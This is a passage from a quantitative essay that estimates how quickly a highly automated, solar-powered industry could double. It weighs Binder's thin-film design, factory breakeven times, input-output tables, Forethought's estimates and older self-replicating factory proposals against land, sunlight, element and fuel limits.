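By a rough calculation, duckweed could collect enough energy to double in less than a day. If a single layer contains 25 g of dry matter per square metre and turns 3% of the sunlight at Binder's site into new plant matter, each square metre stores about 0.4 MJ and gains about 0.5 MJ a day. This is possible even though duckweed is much less efficient than Binder's film, because each square metre contains only a tenth as much energy. Real duckweed takes a day or more to double, partly because it also needs nutrients and space.

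Duckweed therefore shows that a structure powered by sunlight can copy itself within days using only air, water and dissolved minerals, but not that a power supply for factories can do so. The plant stores a little energy for its own use at night, but it doesn't supply electricity to a smelter, keep machines running after dark or transmit power across a continent. These tasks account for about nine of the ten days in Binder's design. Without them, his film would have an energy payback time of 1.2 days, similar to the time duckweed takes to copy itself.

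Binder thinks advanced nanotechnology would face the same difficulty. Machines built atom by atom would still need conductors to move electricity and chemical bonds to store it, so a system that did both would remain in the range of weeks. If such machines could do all their work where they collected the sunlight, the thickness of the solar film would become the main limit. In that case, he writes, energy requirements alone can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

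## The energy built into factories and the doubling time of the whole industry

A solar supply with an energy payback time of ten days still needs smelters, chemical plants and trucks to make its parts, and building these also takes energy. The previous section's figures for Binder's solar design exclude this energy, but an industry that doubles in weeks has to recover it in weeks.

### Why fast growth makes factories expensive

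Suppose a press takes 1,000 MJ to build and stamps ten parts a day, and each part takes 5 MJ for its metal and electricity. Over ten years the press makes 36,500 parts, so building it adds only about 0.03 MJ to each.

Now suppose the industry grows at 10% a day. For every press at work, it has to build a tenth of a new one each day, which takes 100 MJ. Each working press still makes ten parts a day, so the industry uses 10 MJ on new presses for every part, on top of the 5 MJ for the part itself. Growth alone has tripled the energy per part to 15 MJ.

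This is the same as spreading the energy built into each press over ten days of output. In an industry with growth rate λ whose machines rarely wear out, the average machine is 1/λ old, because most machines are recent. At 10% a day, the average age is ten days. At 3% a year, it would be 33 years, longer than most machines last.

Binder measures a factory by its breakeven time, the time it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. The press handles 50 MJ a day and took 1,000 MJ to build, so it breaks even after 20 days. Counting the energy built into factories multiplies the energy per part by 1 + λb, where b is the breakeven time. For the press, this factor is 1 + 0.1 × 20, or 3.

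An aluminium smelting cell does much better than the press. Binder's version is a steel shell on a concrete pad, with carbon blocks as electrodes, a bath of molten salt and its own rectifier to supply direct current. It weighs about 200 tonnes and takes 2.6 terajoules (TJ, a million MJ) to build. Concrete makes up over 40% of the mass but less than 3% of the energy, while the carbon blocks account for 60% of the energy. The cell produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year. At 76 MJ/kg, including the energy that earlier steps put into the alumina, that metal embodies about 62 TJ. The cell therefore takes 2.6/62 = 0.043 years, or 16 days, to produce metal embodying as much energy as it took to build the cell.

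### Adding the factories to the payback time

Making a solar supply takes many such steps. If one step directly adds t days to the payback time, it adds t × (1 + λb) days once its factory counts. Summing over all steps gives a payback time of T + Kλ. Here T is the ordinary payback time, and K is the sum of each step's t multiplied by its b, in days squared. With full reinvestment the growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so:

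K × λ² + T × λ = 1

The equation is quadratic because faster growth makes the factories younger, which raises the payback time, which in turn slows growth. Its positive solution is:

λ = (√(T² + 4K) − T) ÷ 2K

Binder's system with storage and a 1,000 km power line has T = 10.4 days and K = 154 days². Its growth rate is 0.054 per day, or about 20 per year, so the industry doubles in 13 days. If the factories took no energy to build, it would double in seven days. The energy built into them adds about eight days to the payback time.

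| Step | Direct payback (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Contribution to K (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making power-line towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| Machines that install the system | 0.03 | 242 | 6 |
| 31 other steps | 6.5 | 7 | 48 |
| **Total** | **10.4** | **15** | **154** |

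Making the silicon switches in the converters takes about 1% of the direct energy but contributes 11% of K, because a chip plant contains a lot of equipment relative to the energy it uses. Aluminium smelting contributes the most because it uses more than a quarter of all the energy, even though its plants break even quickly.

The energy built into factories has little effect on the industry's doubling time as long as power plants have long payback times. The next table gives solutions to the equation for factories with an average breakeven time of 15 days, as in Binder's design, and for heavier ones that need 60 days.

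| Payback time without factories | Doubling time, free factories | Doubling time, 15-day breakeven | Doubling time, 60-day breakeven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 253 days | 263 days | 289 days |
| 100 days | 69 days | 78 days | 99 days |
| 10 days | 6.9 days | 13 days | 21 days |
| 1 day | 0.7 days | 3.1 days | 5.7 days |

For present solar plants, factories with a 15-day breakeven time lengthen the doubling time by only 4%. If the plants' energy payback time were ten days, the same factories would nearly double the doubling time. Improving the panels further would then shorten it by less than the simple formula suggests. If Binder's system reached its thermodynamic floor of 3.4 days but its factories took as much energy to build as before, the doubling time would fall only from 13 days to about ten.

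The quadratic still leaves something out. It counts the smelter that makes aluminium for the power line, but not the steelworks that made the smelter's shell, nor the factory that made the steelworks. If all of these also had a breakeven time of b, each layer would multiply the energy of the layer before it by λb, and the sum of the whole series would give a simpler result:

λ = 1 ÷ (T + b)

The payback time of its power plants and the breakeven time of its factories together limit how fast an industry like this can grow. With a payback time of 10.4 days and a breakeven time of 15 days, it doubles in about 18 days instead of 13. The quadratic is still a valid upper limit on growth, but a loose one.

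### Delays, and factories like today's

Factories also take time to build. For Binder's plants, producing the materials takes a day or two, and construction and assembly take a week or two. Furnaces then need another week or two to warm up, because their brick linings crack if heated too quickly. Most plants take two to three weeks in total, but aluminium cells and porcelain kilns take up to five. The last column includes these delays and the lags in making the solar supply.

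| Design | Payback time T | K | Doubling time without lags | Doubling time with lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 1.7 days | 77 days² | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| 0 km, with storage | 4.3 days | 66 days² | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 443 days² | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 154 days² | 13 days | 16 days |

The simplest design loses most of its advantage when the energy used to build factories is included. An industry powered by solar film, with no storage or long transmission line, could double in 2.3 days if its factories took no energy to build, but takes 9.2 days when that energy is counted. Its factories are idle at night, so it needs more of them for the same output. Adding batteries lengthens the payback time but hardly changes the doubling time, because the factories can then run around the clock.

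Binder also adds a fixed delay to every link in the supply chain for transport and waiting. Even with a delay of twelve days per link, the four designs double in about ten days to a month.

The construction times are probably the most optimistic part of the calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days to build, as an example of current best practice. If every factory in the 1,000 km system with storage took that long and used energy at a steady rate during construction, the calculated doubling time would be about a month instead of 16 days. The industry would then double five times while each factory was being built.

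The masses of the factories are also uncertain. Binder used Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, to estimate the mass of the lightest plant that could do each job for a year at today's efficiency. He then compared the breakeven times with those of the nearest American industry. His aluminium plants break even after 16 days, compared with 38 for today's, his semiconductor plants after 151, compared with 235, and his battery plants after 40, compared with 42. Trucking differs most, at 38 days compared with 732, because Binder's vehicles never stop and today's spend much of their time parked. The machines that install his system take 242 days to break even, longer than the 68 days for the equipment of today's maintenance builders, because people now do much of that work by hand.

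Assuming the capital intensity of today's factories throughout the supply chain, Binder gets a doubling time of 32 days before accounting for lags. A construction time of 168 days raises this to about eight weeks, which is several times longer than the headline result but still much faster than any industry has grown. The case for doubling within months therefore depends on the untested solar supply, but not on unusually light factories.

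### What input-output tables add

A calculation of this kind counts only energy, whereas Binder's input-output tables include everything each sector needs from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

The same principle applies whether there are two sectors or hundreds. Suppose that adding one unit a year of energy output takes one unit of energy and 0.2 units of machinery, and that adding one unit a year of machinery output takes 0.5 units of energy and 0.3 units of machinery. If only energy were scarce, the economy could grow at 1 per year; if only machinery were, it could grow at 3.3 per year. Because it needs both, it can grow at most at 0.89 per year, and it reaches that rate only if it makes about 24 units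 of machinery for every 100 of energy. Of those 100 units, 89 go into expanding the energy supply and 11 into expanding the machine factories. Von Neumann showed how to find this maximum rate for any number of sectors.

In such a table, a sector's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much of its product as was used, directly or through suppliers, to make the equipment it relies on. As with solar panels, one divided by this time is an upper limit on the growth rate of the whole economy. Binder calculated these times for the automated American economy described earlier, using 2017 data and assuming that factories run as they would in a wartime emergency.

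| Sector | Payback time, current energy supply | Payback time, all-electric on solar |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Machine shops | 19 days | 19 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Material handling equipment | 17 days | 17 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Doubling time of the whole economy** | **220 days** | **527 days** |

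With the current energy supply, no single product comes close to limiting the economy's growth. Oil and gas have the longest payback time, but if that were the only limit, the economy could grow at 9 per year, about eight times the actual rate of 1.15. It grows more slowly because a new factory needs steel, machine tools, buildings and fuel together, and making each of these requires some of the others. This is why free energy would raise the rate only to about 1.5.

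With solar power, the payback time of electricity alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year, and the whole economy reaches 0.48, three-quarters of that limit. Free energy should again allow about 1.5, since electrification changes little besides the energy inputs. Energy is therefore by far the largest limit on an industry that runs on present solar technology, but only one of several for an industry that burns fuel.

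The advantage of burning fuel is temporary, however. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust the world's oil. Growing to that size takes only two doublings, or little more than a year at the highest rate. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would severely damage the climate.

Even if Binder's fast solar supply replaced today's power stations, this economy would take at least five and a half months to double. To double in weeks, an industry would have to redesign its machine tools, steelworks and buildings as thoroughly as its solar panels.

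### How firm are the economy-wide rates?

The rate of 1.15 per year comes from one of the more favourable sets of assumptions. The baseline in *The AI Industrial Explosion* keeps the equipment for human workers and gives 0.79 per year in emergency operation. If mining and fuel become more expensive, equipment takes a month to arrive, and buildings take six months, the rate falls to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If every plant could run all 168 hours of the week, the rate would be 0.95.

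The cost of robots and computers matters more than Binder suggests in his summaries. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that one server can replace more than a hundred workers. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lowers the emergency growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to eighteen, though Binder writes that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. It slows growth as much as switching to solar power does in the same model, although the economy still grows far faster than any today.

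Using American data doesn't seem to bias the result much. A coarser calculation for other rich countries, which assumes free labour and factories running as they do now, gives growth rates from 0.39 per year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and Britain, where the data look unreliable. The United States is at 0.54, exactly the average.

All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's mix is very different. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would be 17% of the output of the fastest-growing economy. Binder expects the change to take several years, with electricity generation doubling in about four years and then again two years later.

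### Estimates that don't use the tables

A much rougher method is to divide the energy needed to make a kilogram of machinery by the industry's specific power, the power it uses per kilogram. If machinery takes 100 MJ/kg to make, collecting the energy for a copy takes 116 days at 10 watts per kilogram and 3.2 years at 1 watt per kilogram. For a large industry that compounds continuously, the doubling times are 80 days and 2.2 years.

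If those figures describe power plants and factories separately, the two times must be added. The first is then the payback time and the second is the breakeven time, so the rough method is another form of λ = 1 ÷ (T + b). The method also makes different machines easy to compare. The desert solar plant worked out earlier took about 40 MJ/kg to build, without its concrete, and delivers 2.3 watts per kilogram, which gives 203 days. Binder's 1,000 km system takes about 18 MJ/kg. Its parts weigh roughly 50 kg per kilowatt, so it delivers 20 watts per kilogram, which gives ten days. His aluminium cell takes 13 MJ/kg and handles about 10 watts per kilogram, which gives the 16 days found above.

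Forethought estimates the doubling time from money instead of energy. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints billions by mistake). If all of that value became new capital, matching the existing stock would take about two years. Forethought treats this as the doubling time, although continuous compounding would shorten it to 1.4 years. Labour accounts for roughly half of the costs, which makes the estimate too optimistic, but automated factories could run at night, and better management by AI might speed them up by a factor of two to four. Forethought's final estimate is about a year or less.

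Forethought also estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that replaced an American labourer paid $40,000 a year, and worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, would earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes factory costs spread over perhaps ten years. If robots double every year, those costs have to be recovered in one year, so they count ten times as much. This correction, which is the energy argument about young factories applied to money, lengthens the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on engineers and managers bring it back to about a year.

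The agreement between these two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely on guessed correction factors of two or more. Forethought is also cautious, and at the end of the same appendix it puts initial doubling times at "a few years, rather than months or decades".

### Two older designs

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the self-copying lunar factory from NASA's 1980 summer study, which was meant to grow from a 100-tonne "seed". Some robots melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to pave a floor, while others dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and bring in soil. One sector separates the soil into useful elements, another turns these into parts and electronics, and a third assembles the parts into machines. The factory expands outwards as a disc, and its sectors have to grow in step so that none holds up the others.

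Freitas and Merkle give the factory's replication time as one year, which looks more like a design target than a limit derived from energy. At 100 MJ/kg, making 100 tonnes of machinery in a year takes a steady 317 kilowatts, or about 3 watts per kilogram of factory. This is within the range for ordinary industrial machines, so a year is plausible on energy grounds.

In Lackner and Wendt's desert colony, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, robots 10 to 30 cm long run on a grid of electrified ceramic tracks, with about one robot for every ten square metres. Some scrape up soil, others carry it to furnaces, and others shape the products into solar cells, tracks and more robots. Because the colony uses only common elements, it needs to process little more soil than ends up in its machines, and it avoids most of the rock crushing that copper requires.

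We can check the colony's doubling time of three to six months against the available sunlight. With today's 22% panels at a site that receives an average of 200 watts per square metre, the colony would collect about 3 MJ per square metre a day. To double in six months, it could use at most 800 MJ per square metre to build panels, tracks, furnaces and robots, and to double in three months it could use at most 400 MJ. An ordinary panel alone takes about 530 MJ per square metre to make, so six months might just be possible with present panels, but three months would need lighter ones.

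Bass's Discover magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself* describes a colony that starts at the size of a football field, doubles every six months and could cover North America in ten years. These figures are inconsistent because ten years at that rate allows only 20 doublings, enough to cover about 5,000 square kilometres. Covering the continent takes 32 doublings, so the doubling time would have to be less than four months, near the fast end of Lackner and Wendt's range.

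The colony's chemistry is more doubtful than its supply of sunlight. The furnaces use carbon to strip oxygen from minerals at up to 2,300 °C, and Freitas and Merkle report that Lackner and Wendt expected hydrogen to leak at such temperatures. Other studies chose acids, which work at lower temperatures and waste less heat. Lackner and Wendt also didn't show that the colony could make every part it needed. The elements for these parts come from the soil, but they didn't list what the robots, sensors and chip plant would contain.

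### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What changes from present practice | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's solar supply and its factories | Thin film, light factories, short lags | 16 days |
| The same with today's capital intensity | Thin film, no lags | 32 days |
| Lackner and Wendt | Small robots, new chemistry | 3–6 months |
| American industry of 2017 with free energy | Full automation | 5.5 months |
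| The same with its current energy supply | Full automation | 7 months |
| The same on solar power | Full automation, all-electric | 17 months |
| 100 MJ/kg at 1–10 watts per kilogram | Little idle time | 80 days to 2.2 years |
| Forethought | Full automation, better management | about 1 year |
| NASA's lunar factory | New factory on the Moon | 1 year per copy |

The longest doubling time in the table is about 50 times the shortest. Most of the gap comes from differences in how much of the industry is assumed to be redesigned. The economy-wide figures assume that people are replaced but the machines are still those of 2017. Binder's shorter figures are based on the least material that can do each of a list of jobs for a year. They also cover only the energy supply and the factories that make it, whereas the input-output rates cover the whole economy. Both sets of figures can be right, because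 a solar supply that could double in 16 days can be part of an economy that takes several months to double.

The size of the machines explains less. Freitas and Merkle argue that replication time tends to rise with the fourth root of a replicator's mass. By that rule, the lunar factory, which weighs 5,000 times as much as Lackner and Wendt's 20 kg robots, should take about eight times as long to copy itself. The published times are a year for the factory and about 139 days for the robots, a factor of only 2.6. Both designs were only proposals, so these figures are weak evidence about any general law.

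### Do chips, robots and vehicles limit growth more than energy?

Binder doubts that mining and smelting would slow a fast-growing industry much, but he thinks making robots, vehicles and silicon chips might. These products have longer supply chains and need more advanced manufacturing, and the limits on their production are harder to calculate from physics.

With present production methods, the objection is already correct, because even with free energy the economy takes about ten times as long to double as the fast solar supply and its factories. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of how automation has contributed to American growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that private business would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with machines improving as fast as they did. They attribute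 this to weak links, the tasks in which progress stays slow and holds back the rest. Slow machine-tool factories would be a weak link of this kind if the energy supply grew very fast.

Better designs might remove the weak links. Binder's solar film saves energy mainly by being thin, but a lathe can't be made much thinner because it has to be stiff to cut accurately, and neither can a crane that has to lift a furnace. However, a machine tool can run all day and be shared among many products, and in the 2017 tables the machine-tool sector needs only 29 days to replace its own output.

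Chips are the component most likely to slow growth in this way, because they take so long to make. Suppose they needed their energy 90 days before the robots and converters containing them started work. In an industry that doubles every 16 days, each joule spent that early counts as much as 49 joules spent when the machines start work. If chips took 1% as much energy as everything else in Binder's 1,000 km system, the doubling time would rise from 16 to about 18 days. If they took 10%, it would rise to about 25 days. These increases are smaller than they would be if the factor stayed at 49, because it falls quickly as growth slows.

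So the energy in chips, even with a long delay, probably doesn't rule out doubling within weeks, but the difficulty of making them might. Few factories in the world can make the lenses, pure chemicals and measuring instruments that a chip plant needs, and this difficulty barely shows up in a calculation of energy use. A young industry could put off the problem by stockpiling chips, which are light and keep well. A stock of a thousand times the number in its first set of machines would last for about ten doublings, or little more than five months at 16 days each. After that, the industry would have to make its own chips as fast as it made everything else.

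## Sunlight and collecting area as limits on total power

If world energy use doubled every 16 days, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in about seven months. An industry on the Earth's surface would have to stop growing well before that, because panels can catch only part of this sunlight and turn only part of what they catch into electricity.

### From the top of the atmosphere to the cable

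Above the atmosphere, a square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. The Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius, which has an area of 127.5 million square kilometres, so it receives about 174,000 terawatts. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc, so the average is 340 watts per square metre over day and night and all latitudes. Clouds and air reflect nearly a quarter of this and absorb about the same amount, leaving roughly 185 watts per square metre at the ground.

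Binder's figure for a sunny site, 200 watts per square metre, is only slightly above that average. It is low for a desert, since flat ground in the Sahara receives about 260. His thin film converts 40 of the 200 watts into electricity.

Today's solar farms deliver much less per square metre of land, perhaps 15 watts, because their panels are less efficient and the rows have to stand apart so that they don't shade one another. A film that lies flat can cover nearly all of the ground.

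### Ceilings on land and sea

At 40 watts per square metre, a million square kilometres of desert, about a ninth of the Sahara, would deliver 40 terawatts. Lackner and Wendt expected a robot colony of that size to produce 25 times the world's electricity output, according to Bass. World output averaged about 1.5 terawatts in the mid-1990s, so their estimate works out to a similar 37 watts per square metre.

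The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's primary energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of 19 terawatts. Fossil fuels supplied 86% of it. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* points out that combustion wastes roughly two-thirds of the energy in those fuels, so about 8 terawatts of electricity might do the same work. The table starts from 19 terawatts. Starting from 8 would add 1.2 doublings to each row.

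| Area covered with panels | Million km² | Power (TW) | Doublings from 19 TW | Area added in the last doubling (million km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert of a million km² | 1 | 40 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| All barren land except ice | 28 | 1,100 | 5.9 | 14 |
| All land | 149 | 6,000 | 8.3 | 75 |
| Land and sea | 510 | 20,000 | 10.0 | 255 |

Solar panels that supplied today's 19 terawatts would cover just under half a million square kilometres, an area about the size of Spain. After seven more doublings they would cover two-fifths of the land, leaving room for little more than one further doubling. The last doubling, from half the land to all of it, would cover as much ground as Asia and Africa together. If it took a year, machines would have to lay panels over an average of 205,000 square kilometres a day, roughly the area of Great Britain. In Binder's design, this doubling would use about 82 billion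 tonnes of iron, more than forty times the world's yearly steel output.

All these figures are for the panels' output. With half a day's storage and a 1,000 km transmission line, Binder's system needs about 50% more film for each watt it delivers, so all the land on Earth would supply factories with about 4,000 terawatts instead of 6,000. Growth would reach this lower limit only 0.6 of a doubling sooner.

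### How soon growth would reach a ceiling

The time an industry takes to grow from power P₀ to a ceiling P₁ is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

time = doubling time × log₂(P₁ ÷ P₀)

As in the toy colony, the date when the industry reaches its ceiling depends only weakly on how high the ceiling is. A ceiling ten times higher takes only about 3.3 more doublings to reach (2^3.3 ≈ 10), which is 3.3 years at one doubling a year or 53 days at 16 days per doubling. An error in the doubling time matters far more. If the industry doubled every two years instead of every year, it would need 16.6 years instead of 8.3 to cover the land.

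The time needed to reach the ceiling depends much more on the growth rate than on the starting point or the ceiling itself. Solar power supplied 8.7% of world electricity generation in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, or about 0.3 terawatts. Reaching 6,000 terawatts, the ceiling for all land, would take 14.3 doublings. Solar output grew by 30% that year, a doubling time of 2.6 years, and at that rate it would reach the ceiling in about 38 years. Total energy supply grew by 1.7%, and at that rate it would take 340 years to reach the same level.

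Real growth would probably slow before the land was full. If the growth rate fell in proportion to the share of land already covered, the industry would cover only half of the land in the time steady exponential growth would take to fill it, and would need another 3.2 doubling times to reach 90%.

### Farms, clouds and oceans

Farmland and pasture occupy about 48 million square kilometres and forests about 40 million, so people would have strong reasons to stop the industry long before it covered all the land. Panels on barren land alone would still provide about 1,100 terawatts, nearly 60 times the present energy supply. Sparing every farm, forest, city and ice sheet would end the industry's growth only 2.4 doublings sooner than covering all the land.

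Lackner answered the objection about land by comparing the colony to a bathroom, which every house needs space for. In Bass he also points out that Americans ploughed up Iowa to grow corn. The Iowa comparison is fair for a colony in one desert, but it doesn't apply to covering continents, because Iowa is only a thousandth of the world's land.

The first panels would go to the sunniest places and later ones to less sunny places. Around 60 degrees north, the ground receives about half as much sunlight over the year as Binder's site and very little in December, so factories there would have to bring in power from the south or shut down in winter. Leaving out Antarctica and Greenland lowers the ceiling for all land by only about a tenth.

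Using the oceans as well as the land would raise the limit on total power more than threefold, which is less than two extra doublings. Solar panels already float on reservoirs and in sheltered coastal waters. In the open ocean, they would have to survive salt and storm waves, which a plastic film held down by staples could not. Floats and moorings would add material to each square metre and lengthen the energy payback time, so the industry would probably fill much of the land first.

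### Scarce elements

Some materials could run short before land does. Binder compares the mass of each element his solar power system needs with the world's reserves and resources. Reserves are deposits that can be mined profitably today, while resources also include poorer and less certain deposits. The last column below shows reserves divided by the mass needed per terawatt.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Resources (million tonnes) | Power at which reserves run out (TW) |
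|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | no figure | 60 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 |
| Tin | 12.4 | 6.0 | no figure | 480 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | at least 350 | 540 |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| Lead | 61 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Iron | 27,500 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3,200 |

Binder writes that iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts and tin near 1,000. The division gives somewhat lower figures, which put the iodine and caesium shortages less than two doublings from today's energy use. He also writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land. His own table doesn't support this, because the design would use up all known copper resources at about 1,700 terawatts, with panels on less than half of the land.

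None of these shortages looks like a firm limit on total power. Binder thinks that it should be possible to make the perovskite layers without caesium and that their iodine could come from seawater, at a higher cost. Seawater contains only about 0.06 g of iodine per tonne, so each watt of capacity would require the iodine from 1.5 tonnes of water. Pumping that much water up 10 metres takes about 0.15 megajoules (MJ), which would lengthen the payback time of the 1,000 km system from 10.4 days to about 12. Extracting the iodine would take additional energy. If neither substitute worked, the industry could go back to silicon cells, with a payback time of months.

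All but a trace of the copper is in the collection cables and the converter windings, where aluminium can replace it. An aluminium wire weighs about half as much as a copper wire of the same resistance, but aluminium takes about twice as much energy per kilogram to produce, so the substitution hardly changes the energy needed. The aluminium wire is thicker, however, which would make the converters bulkier. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, which factories that worked only in daylight wouldn't need.

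Ordinary rock also contains some of almost every element. Lackner and Wendt planned to use common dirt as their only ore, reasoning that a colony with plenty of energy could process more dirt with about 5% iron instead of using ore with 30%. Copper is much harder to get this way because average rock contains only about 0.006%. Crushing rock takes 0.072 MJ per kilogram, so crushing enough for one kilogram of copper takes 1,200 MJ. If all its copper came from such rock, Binder's system would have a payback time of about 23 days instead of ten, not counting the chemistry needed to separate the metal. Scarcity would therefore slow the industry's growth without setting a fixed limit on its size.

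Recycling becomes essential once the industry stops growing, because the parts last only one year. If panels covered all the land and recyclers recovered 95% of the iodine from each year's worn-out film, the industry would still need 27 million tonnes of new iodine a year, over four times today's reserves.

### A hundred trillion robots

Forethought estimates how many robots the Earth can support by assuming that they use 5% of the 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reaching it. If each robot needs 100 watts, like a human body, the limit is 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) robots. Manufacturers have so far made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, so production could grow by a factor of a billion.

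Five per cent would be very hard to reach. It comes to 10,000 terawatts, and at 40 watts per square metre the panels would cover 250 million square kilometres, or 1.7 times all the land on Earth. If all the robots were on land, there would be one for every 1.5 square metres. A hundred watts per robot is also optimistic for heavy work, since Binder allows about a kilowatt for the robots that install his solar fields. With 6,000 terawatts and a kilowatt per robot, the total falls to six trillion robots, about four doublings fewer.

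Forethought expects energy to run out before raw materials. At 70 kg each, a hundred trillion robots would weigh 7 trillion tonnes, about 27 times the world's known iron resources. The industry would have to mine ordinary rock, but the top half metre of the continents contains more than enough iron.

The same power supply also limits how fast the robots can double. Forethought's experience curves give a doubling time of a few hours by the time the Earth is full, or a few days on more conservative assumptions. But the last doubling requires building 50 trillion robots. At 54 MJ/kg, the figure calculated earlier for the industrial robot, that would take all 10,000 terawatts for about seven months. Even at the thermodynamic floor of about 10 MJ/kg, it would take 40 days, during which the existing robots would have no power to work with. Human-sized metal robots therefore can't double in days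 near this ceiling, however good the factories become. They could double that fast only while there were few of them relative to the power available. Forethought also warns that the calculation leaves out factories and other equipment, any of which could slow growth.

### Fuel instead of sunlight

A power station that burns fuel or splits atoms takes up far less land than a solar field of the same output, so it could in principle raise total power above the solar ceiling until its fuel ran out. Binder's table gives a trillion tonnes of carbon in fossil fuel reserves and at least 7.5 times as much in resources. At about 40 MJ per kilogram of carbon, a typical value for today's mix of coal, oil and gas reserves, the reserves hold 4 × 10²² joules.

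Nuclear fuel contains far more energy per kilogram. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper on travel between galaxies, compares nuclear fuels for spacecraft. Splitting uranium-235 turns about 0.09% of its mass into energy, or roughly 80 million MJ per kilogram. Fusing deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, turns 0.375% of their mass into energy, about four times as much.

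The table is based on assumed totals of about 8 million tonnes of uranium in known deposits and 4.5 billion tonnes dissolved in the sea. Present reactors split only about 0.6% of mined uranium. Breeder reactors could split nearly all of it by turning the rest into usable fuel.

| Fuel | Energy as heat (joules) | Lasts at 19 TW | Lasts at 6,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel reserves | 4 × 10²² | 67 years | 2.5 months |
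| Fossil fuel resources | 3 × 10²³ | 500 years | 19 months |
| Uranium deposits, present reactors | 4 × 10²¹ | 7 years | 8 days |
| Uranium deposits, breeder reactors | 6 × 10²³ | 1,000 years | 3 years |
| Uranium in seawater, breeder reactors | 4 × 10²⁶ | 600,000 years | 2,000 years |
| Deuterium in seawater, fusion | 1.5 × 10³¹ | 25 billion years | 80 million years |

These times are for supplying 6,000 terawatts of heat. If power stations turned 40% of the heat into electricity, supplying 6,000 terawatts of electricity would use up each stock 2.5 times as fast.

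Fossil fuel and the known uranium deposits can help an industry grow but can't sustain it at the solar ceiling for more than a few years. If the industry doubled every year, even the full fossil fuel resources would run out after 8.4 years, about when its power reached the solar ceiling for all land. Only seawater uranium and fusion could sustain that level for long. Extracting the uranium means processing about 300,000 tonnes of seawater per kilogram. The figure for deuterium assumes reactors that run on deuterium alone, which are harder to build than those that also use tritium. Tritium hardly occurs in nature and would have to be made from lithium, whose deposits are limited.

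With enough of these fuels, heat would limit total power on Earth before land or fuel did, because a nuclear plant adds all its energy to what the planet already receives from the Sun.

### Collectors in space

In an orbit without night, a panel facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts per square metre all the time, nearly seven times the average at a sunny site on the ground. This strong, steady sunlight is the main argument for putting computers in orbit, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026).

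A kilogram of solar panel in low orbit has about 33 MJ more energy than it had on the ground, but launching it takes far more than this because the rocket also has to accelerate its own fuel. A reusable rocket the size of SpaceX's Starship would burn roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane to carry 100 tonnes of cargo, or about 500 MJ per kilogram. That is around ten times the energy needed to make a kilogram of panel. If the industry had to make the methane from carbon dioxide and water, launching would take about twice as much again.

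Whether the extra sunlight in orbit is worth the energy of launch depends on the panel's weight. An ordinary panel weighing 11.6 kg per square metre takes 530 MJ per square metre to make and 5,800 MJ to launch. Its energy payback time would be about 240 days in orbit, compared with about 175 days on the ground. A film as light as Binder's would take only 50 MJ per square metre to launch, and its payback time in orbit would be just under two days. On the ground, the payback time for the film alone is 1.2 days, but a ground system also needs batteries for the night, which a factory in constant sunlight could do without. The estimate for orbit leaves out the frame that would hold the film flat and the radiators that would cool the factory.

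Launch price is currently a bigger obstacle than energy. The methane needed to launch a kilogram of cargo costs only a few dollars, but Ellery's *Solar Power Satellites for Clean Energy Enabled through Disruptive Technologies* gives a launch price of $20,000 per kilogram and reports that power satellites would need less than $200. Forethought's interview *will we put data centers in space* gives a similar target of around $100 or less for orbital computing. Scientific American also doesn't expect orbital data centres to be cost-effective unless launch prices fall substantially.

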